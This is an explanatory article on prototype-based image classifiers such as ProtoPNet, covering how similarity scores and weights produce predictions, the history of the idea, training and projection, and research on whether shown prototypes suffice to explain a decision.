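# Prototype-based networks: explaining predictions by similarity to learned prototypes, and the difficulty of inspecting prototypes in latent space

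## What is a prototype-based network, and what is it meant to explain?

A prototype-based network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring how closely the input, or parts of it, match a set of reference points, called prototypes, learned from training data. The comparison produces the answer and also gives a person a reason for it, in the form of similar examples. Most of the research concerns images. For *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) gathered 53 papers from leading venues for the years 2019 to 2025, and 42 of them dealt with images. However, *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) also lists uses in medical diagnosis, language processing and time-series analysis.

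The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. Given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the network outputs the species name and explains it with pairs of similar image crops. For example, one pair shows the bird's head next to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow from the training set, and another shows its wing bars next to another bird's wing bars. Each pair has a score for how similar the two parts are. In the paper's example, the photograph scores 3.954 against a prototype for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, but only 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

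### From pixels to prototypes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, here the 200 bird species. The first stage of a neural classifier is its backbone, which turns the raw input into vectors (lists of numbers). ProtoPNet's backbone is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, then more filters over the results, through many layers. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell corresponds to one square of the photograph and holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Chen and colleagues chose the length by testing.

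Each of those 49 vectors is a latent patch, and the space they lie in is the latent space. Two latent patches are close together when their corresponding numbers are nearly equal. Nobody assigns a meaning to each coordinate, such as having the seventeenth record beak length, and training does not make the coordinates take on such meanings.

A prototype is another point in the same space. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, so 2,000 in all. For every prototype, the network finds the nearest latent patch and converts the distance into a similarity score, which is high when the distance is small. It then multiplies each score by a weight that links the prototype to a species. The product is the prototype's contribution to that species, and the network predicts the species with the largest total. With a weight of about 1, the sparrow's head adds about 3.954 to the total for "clay-coloured sparrow".

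The region of the input that can influence a latent patch is its receptive field. This is usually much larger than the corresponding square tile of the photograph, 32 pixels on a side, because every convolutional layer mixes in values from neighbouring positions. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that the average receptive field was the entire image in most of the backbones used in earlier work. The smallest, in a backbone named VGG19, covered about 70% of the image. Calling a patch "this head" is therefore a simplification, because the tail and the branch may also have affected the similarity score.

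### Explanations built in, and explanations added afterwards

An ordinary image classifier also turns a photograph into vectors and the vectors into a species, but it makes no comparison that a person could inspect. People usually explain its outputs post hoc, by applying a separate method after the model is trained. A common example is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the output.

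Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's designers, made the best-known case against relying on such methods in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that if an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which 10% is wrong has little reason to rely on it in any particular case.

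An explanation can predict a model's outputs well without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what the model computed. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did as well. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a fitted model can use race to reproduce the scores even if the COMPAS formula never uses it.

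Another complaint is that post-hoc explanations leave too much out. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which pixels were relevant, but not how the network used them.

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) also warn that it may be easy to construct several convincing but conflicting explanations of the same classification, none of them correct. They point to activation maximisation, which searches for the input that most strongly activates part of a network. The raw results tend to be grey and unreadable, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. The final image then reflects both the network and the constraints, and a viewer cannot tell which features come from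 which.

Despite these arguments, post-hoc explanations can be useful, because an approximation can be good enough for its purpose. Carmichael and colleagues, who share Rudin's preference, cite studies in which post-hoc explanations improved people's performance on some tasks, and others in which they made no difference or did harm. But the arguments show that a post-hoc explanation needs separate evidence that it matches the model.

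A prototype-based network is meant to explain its predictions without a second model. The similarities in the explanation are the same numbers that the network weights and adds up to reach its decision; in Rudin's words, they "are the actual computations of the model". In the original experiments, Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on six backbones. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower, and on two backbones it was slightly higher.

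Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, but does not necessarily create trust, since people may reasonably decide against it.

Networks that show prototypes usually have built-in explanations, but not always. *OPAL* (2026), which presents a newer network of the built-in kind, also describes methods that derive prototypes from an already trained classifier without changing its predictions. Rudin's question about faithfulness applies to those methods as it does to any other post-hoc explanation. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that networks like ProtoPNet, whose explanations are built in, are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods.

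### Where the idea comes from

Classifying by comparison long predates prototype-based networks. Rudin and colleagues trace it to nearest-neighbour classification, which dates from papers published in 1951 and 1967. To classify a new case, the method finds the k training examples closest to it and takes their majority label. It needs no training, and the neighbours serve as the explanation. But comparing each new case with the whole training set is slow, and the nearest example may be unrepresentative of its class.

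Prototype methods keep a small set of representative cases. In learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen developed, each class has one or more prototypes. For each training example, the algorithm finds the nearest prototype and moves it towards the example if their classes agree, and away if they disagree. In 2011, Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani instead selected prototypes from the real training examples. According to *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), their method draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and tries to keep three counts low: the prototypes, the examples that no ball of their own class covers, and the examples that a ball of the wrong class covers.

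Studies of how people make decisions inspired a parallel tradition in artificial intelligence, case-based reasoning. Experienced fire officers, for instance, match a new fire to typical cases they know how to handle. In the standard account, case-based reasoning has four steps: retrieve a similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain what was learned. A prototype-based network mainly borrows the first two steps. It retrieves the nearest prototypes and reuses their class labels, but it does not revise or retain anything after training.

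The closest ancestor of prototype-based networks is probably the Bayesian Case Model (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015). It sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real observation, the prototype, plus the few features that matter for membership. In a collection of recipes, it found a chili cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the important features.

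Kim and colleagues also tested whether this helped people by asking 24 participants to assign recipes, described only by their ingredients, to one of four to six clusters. Participants chose correctly 85.9% of the time when each cluster was shown as the ingredient list of its prototype, compared with 71.3% when it was shown as a list of top ingredients from a standard topic model. They took about as long with either format and expressed no clear preference, so they do not seem to have noticed that the prototypes helped them more.

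This is decent evidence that a real example can convey what a group has in common, but it applies only partly to neural networks. The participants compared beer with beer and tomato with tomato, using words they already knew, while the features in a latent space are unnamed numbers.

Neural networks entered this line of work because distances between raw inputs work badly for images. Two photographs of the same sparrow in different poses may share hardly any pixel values. The remedy is to learn the distance. Rudin and colleagues point out that learning a distance $d$ between inputs amounts to the same thing as learning a mapping $\phi$ into a latent space and taking ordinary straight-line distance there:

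$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute and picture. The function $\phi$, which is the backbone in a prototype-based network, entirely determines whether two birds count as alike.

Li, Liu and colleagues built the first network with a layer of prototypes in latent space, using whole images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues then used prototypes for parts of images. Rudin and colleagues explain the reason for this change with the example of a strawberry cheesecake recipe, which resembles a plain cheesecake recipe in one respect and a strawberry pancake recipe in another. Comparing it with either recipe as a whole would miss these partial similarities.

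### What "prototype" can mean

Li, Liu and colleagues already complained in 2017 that the word was overloaded. At least four uses are in circulation:

- A prototype can be a real training example, as in the Bayesian Case Model. Anyone can look it up and read it.
- It can be the average of a class. This is the sense in few-shot learning, where a classifier has to cope with new classes after seeing only a handful of labelled examples. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, pass the examples of a class through the backbone and take the mean of the resulting vectors. Each class has exactly one prototype, and nothing requires the mean to correspond to any realistic picture.
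- It can be a free vector, a point that training moves to wherever in latent space it best serves the training objective. ProtoPNet's prototypes begin this way. A later step, projection, replaces each one with the nearest latent patch from a real training image of the same class. Carmichael and colleagues note that some later designs leave projection out, usually because accuracy is better without it.
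- It can stand for a part of an input, such as a head or a wing. This is a matter of how much the prototype covers and is independent of where its numbers came from, so a prototype for a part may be either a free vector or a copy of a real patch.

In ProtoPNet and related networks, the prototype is strictly a vector. The explanation illustrates it with a crop of the training photograph that the vector came from. Users see only the crop, so they can easily confuse the two.

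### The two claims

According to Elhadri and colleagues, people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable because its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two reasons concern how the model reaches its decision and the third concerns what the prototypes represent, and either claim can be true without the other.

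One claim is that anyone can check the network's decision by multiplying each similarity score by its weight and adding the results. This is true of the last step, but users normally see only part of the sum. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond $L_2$* that ProtoPNet's explanations show a fixed number of the highest-scoring prototypes, while the number needed to guarantee the prediction is not known in advance. The prototypes left out could, in principle, have changed the result.

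The other claim is that the terms of the sum are readable, so a person who sees the two heads side by side understands what the 3.954 measures. Rudin and colleagues accept that people may be unable to follow the whole mapping from an image to its features, but suggest that a person may still be able to verify by eye that the network has extracted a particular concept. That claim is as much about human perception as about the network, and the arithmetic of the last layer does not support it.

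## How does ProtoPNet turn an image into a class score?

After the backbone has turned a photograph into latent patches, ProtoPNet needs only ordinary arithmetic to score each species.

### From latent patches to class totals

Chen and colleagues used the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier as the backbone and added two layers that recombine the numbers at each grid position separately. The output is the 7 by 7 grid of latent patches, each a vector of $D$ numbers. The second added layer ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps every coordinate of every latent patch to a value between 0 and 1.

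The network compares a latent patch $z$ with a prototype $p$ by their squared distance, in which every coordinate counts equally:

$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (z_i - p_i)^2$$

With 2,000 prototypes and 49 patches, one photograph requires 98,000 of these distances. The network converts each of them into a similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The logarithm is natural, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. *This Looks Like Those* (2023), which presents a later variant of ProtoPNet, states that $\epsilon$ prevents numerical overflow. A perfect match ($d = 0$) would otherwise mean dividing by zero. Adding $\epsilon$ gives it a score of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, the highest possible value. The similarity falls toward zero as the distance grows but never reaches it.

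Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per grid position, which together form its activation map. The network keeps the largest as the prototype's similarity score $s_j$. The total for class $k$ is a weighted sum over all the prototypes, with no constant term:

$$t_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

Finally, a softmax turns the totals, or logits, into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{t_k}}{\sum_l e^{t_l}}$$

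The softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the species with the largest total is also the one with the highest probability.

Similarities are always above zero, so even unrelated species receive points, and only the differences between totals affect the prediction. For the clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a total of 27.895 for the correct species and about 5 for a cardinal, an indigo bunting and two other birds.

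### A woodpecker, worked through

The paper's fullest example is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Chen and colleagues show three prototypes for the correct species and three for a close rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker. The table gives their scores, weights and contributions, along with the squared distance that each score implies. To get the distance, one solves the similarity formula for $d^2$:

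$$d^2 = \frac{1 - \epsilon e^{s}}{e^{s} - 1}$$

| Species | Prototype | Similarity score | Implied squared distance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | head | 6.499 | 0.0014 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | wing | 4.392 | 0.012 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | third shown | 3.890 | 0.021 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded | first shown | 2.452 | 0.094 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
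| Red-cockaded | second shown | 2.125 | 0.136 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | third shown | 1.945 | 0.167 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The distances are calculated with an assumed $\epsilon$ of 0.0001, because the main text of the paper does not specify a value. The choice has little effect on any distance except the head's. The head's score of 6.499 is possible only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0015, and any value of 0.0001 or less gives a squared distance between 0.0014 and 0.0015.

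The three contributions shown for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929 of its total of 32.736, so almost half of the points come from prototypes that the figure omits. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the three visible prototypes supply 6.962 of 16.886. The two totals differ by 15.85, so after the softmax, the correct species, the red-bellied woodpecker, is about 7.6 million times ($e^{15.85}$) as probable as the red-cockaded woodpecker.

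The similarity function is very steep when the distance is near zero. In the sparrow example, the Brewer's sparrow prototype scored 1.447, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.31. The woodpecker's head scored 4.5 times as high, with a squared distance about 220 times smaller. Adding 0.001 to each squared distance would lower the woodpecker's head score by about 0.5 and the Brewer's sparrow score by about 0.0025.

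Over most of this range, the score is roughly $-2\log d$, so halving the distance adds a little under 1.4. A near-perfect match can therefore outweigh several moderate ones. Projection makes each prototype a copy of a training patch, and that patch gets the maximum score against the prototype, which is 9.21 when $\epsilon$ is 0.0001.

The distances don't really support reading 6.499 as "very similar" and 1.447 as "not similar". If $D$ is 128, a squared distance of 0.31 means that the two vectors differ by about 0.05 in a typical coordinate, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the woodpecker's head, the difference is about 0.003. Both pairs are close compared with the largest possible squared distance, which is 128. Whether 0.31 counts as near or far depends on how widely the backbone spreads patches in latent space, so a score of 4 may not mean the same thing in two different networks.

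Later designs change the formula. *This Looks Like Those* replaces the single point with a ball and gives every patch inside it the same top score, which flattens the steep peak in the score. Others use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1, so no match can score several times higher than a fairly good one. Of the 14 models compared in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025), eight use ordinary distance and most of the rest use angles or probability distributions. Moffett, Willard and colleagues found in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that switching ProtoPNet from distance to an angular similarity made it much less sensitive to its training settings.

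### What the maximum discards

Taking the maximum reduces 49 numbers to one, and some of the lost information could matter to a birdwatcher.

The class score doesn't reflect how many places in an image match a prototype. A photograph with two matching wing bars gets the same score as a photograph with one if the best match is equally good. When the number of spots or stripes separates two species, the network can use that number only if the backbone has encoded it in a single latent patch.

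ProtoPNet also discards the arrangement of parts. It matches each prototype to its best position independently of the others, so a head below a tail scores as well as a head above it. Two prototypes can also match the same patch, so that two rows of the explanation rest on one piece of the image. The backbone may again compensate to some extent, because a latent patch usually draws on much more of the photograph than its own tile. But a user who sees a crop of a head and a crop of a wing can't tell whether their relative position affected the score.

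Some later networks keep more of this information. Li and colleagues describe Deformable ProtoPNet, in which each prototype is a 3 by 3 arrangement of smaller patches that can shift position, so their layout affects the score.

The maximum also ignores whether a match is specific to one place. A prototype of blurred foliage may match 40 of the 49 positions about equally well, and it still gets full credit for the best one. ProtoPool, another successor of ProtoPNet, reduces this problem by subtracting the average similarity over the whole grid from the maximum. Soria and colleagues write this "focal similarity" as

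$$s_j = \max_{z}\, s(z, p_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{z}\, s(z, p_j)$$

Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 4 at every position, and another has 4 at one position and 0.5 everywhere else. ProtoPNet gives both a score of 4. Focal similarity gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of about 3.4.

### What the weights mean

At the start of training, the weight from a prototype to its own species is 1 and the weight to every other species is −0.5. A later training stage adjusts these values and pushes the weights to other species towards zero. Chen and colleagues did this so that the network would rely less on elimination, which means classifying a bird as one species because it lacks a feature of another.

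ProtoPNet's final weights can be negative. Elhadri and colleagues write that the model constrains them to be positive, but the original paper contains no such constraint. Its training objective penalises the absolute size of the weights connecting each prototype to species other than its own, which pulls them towards zero but doesn't forbid negative values. If the weight connecting a Brewer's sparrow head prototype to the clay-coloured sparrow remains negative, for example, a good match with that prototype lowers the clay-coloured sparrow's score.

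Adding the same constant to all 200 weights of one prototype raises every species' score by the same amount, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The starting weights of 1 and −0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.5 and 0. One can rewrite any ProtoPNet this way to have no negative weights without changing its predictions.

When two species are compared, a match with a prototype favours the one for which the prototype has the larger weight. If a prototype has a weight of 1.0 for species A and 1.2 for species B, a match raises A's score but raises B's more, which moves the decision towards B. A user who reads only A's list of contributions would mistake the match for evidence for A. In ProtoPNet this should be rare, because each prototype belongs to one species and its weights for the others are close to zero. It is a bigger concern in networks where classes share prototypes.

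Each class score is a weighted sum, so several networks can be combined without changing the form of the explanation. Chen and colleagues train three ProtoPNets with different backbones and add their logits, which gives one longer weighted sum with 30 prototypes for each species. Averaging the networks' probabilities, the more common method, would not preserve this form, because an average of softmax outputs is generally not the softmax of a single sum of contributions.

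On uncropped photographs, the combined network reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% for the three networks it combines. But its score sheet is three times as long as a single network's, and the scores come from three latent spaces with no common scale.

### Trees and shared prototypes

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduces ProtoTree, which uses a binary tree of prototypes instead of a weighted sum to get from similarity scores to a class. Each internal node holds one prototype. The network finds the latent patch nearest to that prototype and converts the distance into a probability that the prototype is present somewhere in the image. One branch from the node stands for "present" and the other for "absent". Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities.

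The routing is soft, meaning that the image goes down both branches of every node, with probabilities that add up to 1. The weight of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the prediction is the weighted average over all the leaves. For example, if the root prototype is present with probability 0.9 and the next one with probability 0.2, the leaf for "present, then absent" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

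Reading off the most probable path is therefore an approximation, and it works best when the probabilities at the nodes are close to 0 or 1. In a tree with nine levels, a path that follows a branch with probability 0.95 at every node carries only 63% of the weight. The path passes only nine of the 511 prototypes in a full tree of this depth, so it is a short summary. ProtoTree also explicitly uses the absence of a prototype as evidence, a kind of reasoning that Chen and colleagues tried to discourage.

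ProtoPool keeps the weighted sum but lets classes share prototypes. Li and colleagues explain that it learns a common pool of prototypes and which of them to assign to each class's slots. Many woodpeckers have a red patch on the head, and ProtoPNet has to learn a separate prototype for each species that needs one. Elhadri and colleagues point out that this leads to many redundant prototypes, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. With a shared pool, one prototype can serve the whole group. But a match then narrows down the species less, so users have to look at the combination of matches to see why the network chose one woodpecker over another.

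### Do the displayed prototypes settle the prediction?

The woodpecker's three visible prototypes account for about half of its total. A user who sees only those three knows that every hidden prototype scores at most 3.890, assuming the list shows the highest scores. If all ten red-cockaded prototypes scored 3.890, with weights of about 1.07, that species would get nearly 42 points. The printed totals rule this out, but the pictures alone don't.

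Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, turn this worry into a precise question: how much does one have to state about an image's similarities before the prediction follows with certainty? They borrow the notion of an abductive explanation from formal logic. Let the network $\kappa$ assign class $c$ to an image $v$, let $f$ be the backbone, and let $\phi$ be a list of facts about the latent representation of $v$. The list is an abductive latent explanation if the network assigns $c$ to every input that satisfies it:

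$$\forall x:\ \phi(f(x), f(v)) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

Their illustration is an invented network with five prototypes that separates emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Score, image A | Score, image B | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
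| Royal's beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

For image A, the emperor penguin class gets 47 points and the royal penguin class gets 115, so the network predicts "royal penguin". An explanation that shows only the top prototype would show the royal's beak, with a score of 8. But image B has the same top prototype with the same score, and the network predicts "emperor penguin", by 137 points to 115. The same explanation fits two different predictions, so it cannot be a sufficient reason for either.

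Soria and colleagues find a sufficient list by starting with the highest-scoring prototype and adding the next highest until the prediction is certain. At each step they check the worst case for every rival class. A prototype not on the list can score anything from 0 to the lowest score on the list. They set the unlisted prototypes that favour the rival to that upper limit and those that favour the predicted class to 0, then test whether the predicted class still outscores the rival.

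For image A, two prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction. Once the list includes the emperor's neck patch, which scores 3, no unlisted prototype can score above 3. Even in the worst case, the royal wins by 95 points to the emperor's 81. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but the guarantee depends on its low score. A list that guarantees a prediction can therefore differ from the list of supporting reasons a person would expect to see.

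Real networks need much longer lists. On the 200 bird species, Soria and colleagues found that guaranteeing a prediction took 239 prototypes on average, from an initial ten per species. The average was 25 for a dataset of car models and 897 for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Of the seven datasets, only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had an average below ten.

They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for these networks. That is probably too strong a claim about individual images, since an average above ten does not mean that nearly every image needs more than ten prototypes. The average for correctly classified cars was only 12.3, so many of those images may well have needed ten or fewer. The evidence that ten prototypes are usually too few is much stronger for the birds.

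The method may also overstate how many prototypes are needed. Its worst case treats the hidden scores as independent, but a latent patch's distance from one prototype limits its possible distances from the others. If the patch lies 0.1 from prototype A, and A lies 1.0 from prototype B, then by the triangle inequality the patch lies between 0.9 and 1.1 from B. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, its similarity to B is therefore between 0.60 and 0.80, a range we can work out without listing B's score.

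Soria and colleagues use this in two more methods, one based on the triangle inequality and one on intersecting spheres around the prototypes. Both add pairs of a patch and a prototype until the prediction is certain, then remove every unnecessary pair. For correctly classified birds, the triangle method needed about 671 pairs. The simpler method used an average of 217 prototypes for correct predictions, but stating a prototype's highest score restricts all 49 patches at once, so this amounts to 10,632 pairs. The geometry therefore greatly reduces the number of pairs, but 671 is still too many for a person to read.

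When the network was wrong, the lists were longer, with 352 prototypes instead of 217 for the birds and 141 instead of 12 for the cars. With the triangle method, a misclassified bird required all 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the list as a sign of uncertainty. That seems reasonable, although wrong predictions presumably tend to have a small gap between the two largest totals, and that gap would take much less computation than the list.

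The guarantee is demanding because it covers every latent representation that fits the list, including many that no photograph would produce. A user may be content with less, such as the complete scoring sheets of the two leading species, which cover 20 prototypes in total. Those sheets would explain why one woodpecker scored higher than the other, but not why both scored higher than the remaining 198 species.

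The length of the list also depends on the design. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria and colleagues trained several types of network on the same bird images and applied the simpler method to each. The list averaged 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet, which uses cosine similarity, and 18 for PIP-Net, whose weights are mostly zero and never negative. The lengths varied widely, with a standard deviation of 218 for ProtoPNet and 38 for PIP-Net. ProtoPool's 67 prototypes are about 30% of its small pool, a larger share than ProtoPNet's 314 out of 2,000.

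The ranking is different on a dataset of 102 flower species, where PIP-Net needed 135 prototypes, ProtoPNet 199 and TesNet 295. PIP-Net's result for the birds shows that a guarantee can be short enough for a person to read through, but no design has achieved this reliably so far.

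## How are prototypes learned, and what does tying them to training examples guarantee?

ProtoPNet learns from photographs labelled only with the species, so it has to find useful parts without anyone marking the heads or wings. Chen and colleagues train it in three repeatable stages. First, gradient descent shapes the latent space. Then projection ties each prototype to a training image, and a final fit sets the weights of the last layer.

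### Shaping the latent space

During gradient descent, the backbone and the prototypes change together while the last layer's weights stay fixed. The algorithm takes a small batch of images, works out how each adjustable number affects a training loss, and nudges every number in the direction that lowers the loss. ProtoPNet's loss has three terms, with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ setting their relative importance:

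$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species, averaged over the images. The cluster cost (Clst) and the separation cost (Sep) depend on distances in latent space. For $n$ training images, where image $i$ belongs to species $y_i$ and $P_{y_i}$ is that species' set of ten prototypes,

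$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p\rVert^2$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 latent patches of image $i$.

For each photograph, the cluster cost is the distance between the closest pair of a latent patch and a prototype of the correct species. Training reduces this distance, pulling the two together. A sparrow photograph needs only one patch near one sparrow prototype to have a low cluster cost. Its other 48 patches and the other nine sparrow prototypes don't affect it.

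The separation cost is the smallest distance between any patch of the photograph and any of the 1,990 prototypes of other species, with a minus sign in front, so training increases that distance. All other pairs are at least as far apart, so the whole photograph moves away from the wrong prototypes.

The fixed starting weights of 1 and −0.5 add to the push, because a match with another species' prototype lowers the correct species' total and raises the cross-entropy. These weights are equivalent to 1.5 and 0, so the negative value only strengthens the pressure that weights of 1 and 0 would already create, by making the differences between totals 1.5 times as large.

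### Projection and the last layer

Projection moves each prototype to the nearest of a set of candidates:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j\rVert$$

The candidates, $Z_j$, are all the latent patches from training photographs of the prototype's own species. The bird dataset, CUB-200-2011, has about 30 training photographs per species, so each prototype has roughly 1,450 candidates.

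*ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which adapts the design to brain recordings, notes that the original ProtoPNet projected its prototypes only at epochs 10, 20 and 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between projections, the prototypes moved freely. Any change to the backbone also moves the patches in latent space, so a prototype remains an exact copy of a patch only if the backbone stays the same after the last projection.

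The last-layer stage respects this by changing only the weights. It minimises

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda \sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} \lvert w_{kj}\rvert$$

With the backbone and prototypes fixed, each training image is represented by a list of 2,000 similarity scores. The problem is then convex, so it has no local minimum worse than the best solution. The second term is the penalty, described earlier, that pushes the other-species weights towards zero.

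Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) reimplemented ProtoPNet in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They could not reach this sparsity when the other-class weights started at −0.5, so they started them at 0. On the bird images, 99.3% of the 400,000 weights ended within 0.001 of zero. The rest included about one negative weight for every four positive ones, so the trained network still used some reasoning by elimination.

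### How strong is the projection theorem?

Projection moves 2,000 prototypes at once, which could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the network made it by a wide enough margin and each prototype moves only a little compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch.

The required margin depends on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which governs how much movement the theorem allows. With ten prototypes per class, the correct class can lose at most

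$$\Delta_{\max} = 10\,\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and each wrong class can gain at most the same amount. The product inside the logarithm lies between 2 and 2.25, so $\Delta_{\max}$ is between 6.9 and 8.1. The two largest totals must therefore be at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart, which is about 14 to 16 points.

A lead of 14 points is very large, since it means the network assigns the correct species about a million times the probability of the runner-up. The red-bellied woodpecker in the previous section led by 15.85 points, and even that would be enough only for some values of $\delta$. The bound also grows with the number of prototypes per class, and with one per class, a lead of about 1.5 points would be enough.

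The theorem has several other assumptions:

- The patch of the image that was nearest to a prototype before projection is still the nearest afterwards.
- Each prototype of a wrong class moves by no more than a fraction of its distance from the image's nearest patch, less a small constant. The fraction depends on $\delta$ and is never more than about 0.2.
- Each prototype of the correct class moves by no more than $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ times that distance, which is always less than 0.42 times, and the nearest patch lies within $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ of the prototype.
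- Every class has the same number of prototypes.
- The last layer's weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the others.

The assumption about weights is false when projection first runs, because the other-class weights are then −0.5. The argument still works if the weights are treated as 1.5 and 0, but the required lead rises to between 21 and 24 points.

The limits on how far a prototype can move are hardest to meet for the images that match it best. When a prototype takes its new value from a training photograph, it moves the whole distance to that photograph's nearest patch. The theorem allows less than 42% of that distance, so the photograph falls outside the guarantee. This case is harmless, since the prototype's score on that photograph can only rise. But it shows a weakness in Chen and colleagues' reassurance that the cluster cost keeps the movements small, because the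 cluster cost also shrinks the distances against which the theorem measures them.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so most predictions may stay the same after projection even when they are not met. *ProtoSolo* (2025) presents a network that classifies by activating a single prototype. Peng, He and Chen trained both this network and ProtoPNet with and without projection, and both were more accurate without it, which suggests that projection reduces accuracy in practice.

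Whether or not these conditions hold, after the last projection every prototype is identical to the latent patch of a known training photograph of the right species, which anyone can look up. No prototype can therefore end up in a part of latent space that contains no real data. But the theorem covers only predictions, and projection doesn't ensure that the patch is typical of the species, that it shows the bird, or that it differs from the species' other nine prototypes.

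### Why prototypes repeat each other

The training loss never compares two prototypes of the same species, so it doesn't penalise them for being alike. One good match is enough to keep the cluster cost low, and the separation cost involves only prototypes of other species. The cross-entropy falls whenever the correct species' total score rises, and a prototype on the most distinctive part usually raises that score most. If a species is easiest to recognise by its wing, ten prototypes on the wing can add more to the score than ten spread over the body. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a case in which six of a species' ten prototypes learned nearly the same wing pattern.

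Projection can make two similar prototypes identical. If their vectors lie close together, they may have the same nearest training patch, and the update rule allows both to become copies of it.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* attributes redundant prototypes to neural collapse, a pattern seen late in the training of ordinary classifiers. After a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the features of each class contract towards their average. If the features of every sparrow patch converge to one point, the class's ten prototypes will converge there too. This would explain why mild penalties on similar prototypes fail, because the cross-entropy eventually outweighs them. However, the original finding concerned a single final feature vector for each image. Applying it to every patch is a stronger assumption, and if it held completely,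 a sparrow's head and tail would have identical features.

Other prototypes represent the background. Many birds live in characteristic places, so water or foliage can help predict the species, and Elhadri and colleagues attribute background prototypes to such biases in the data. Chen and colleagues automatically prune prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several species, because they noticed that these usually represent background.

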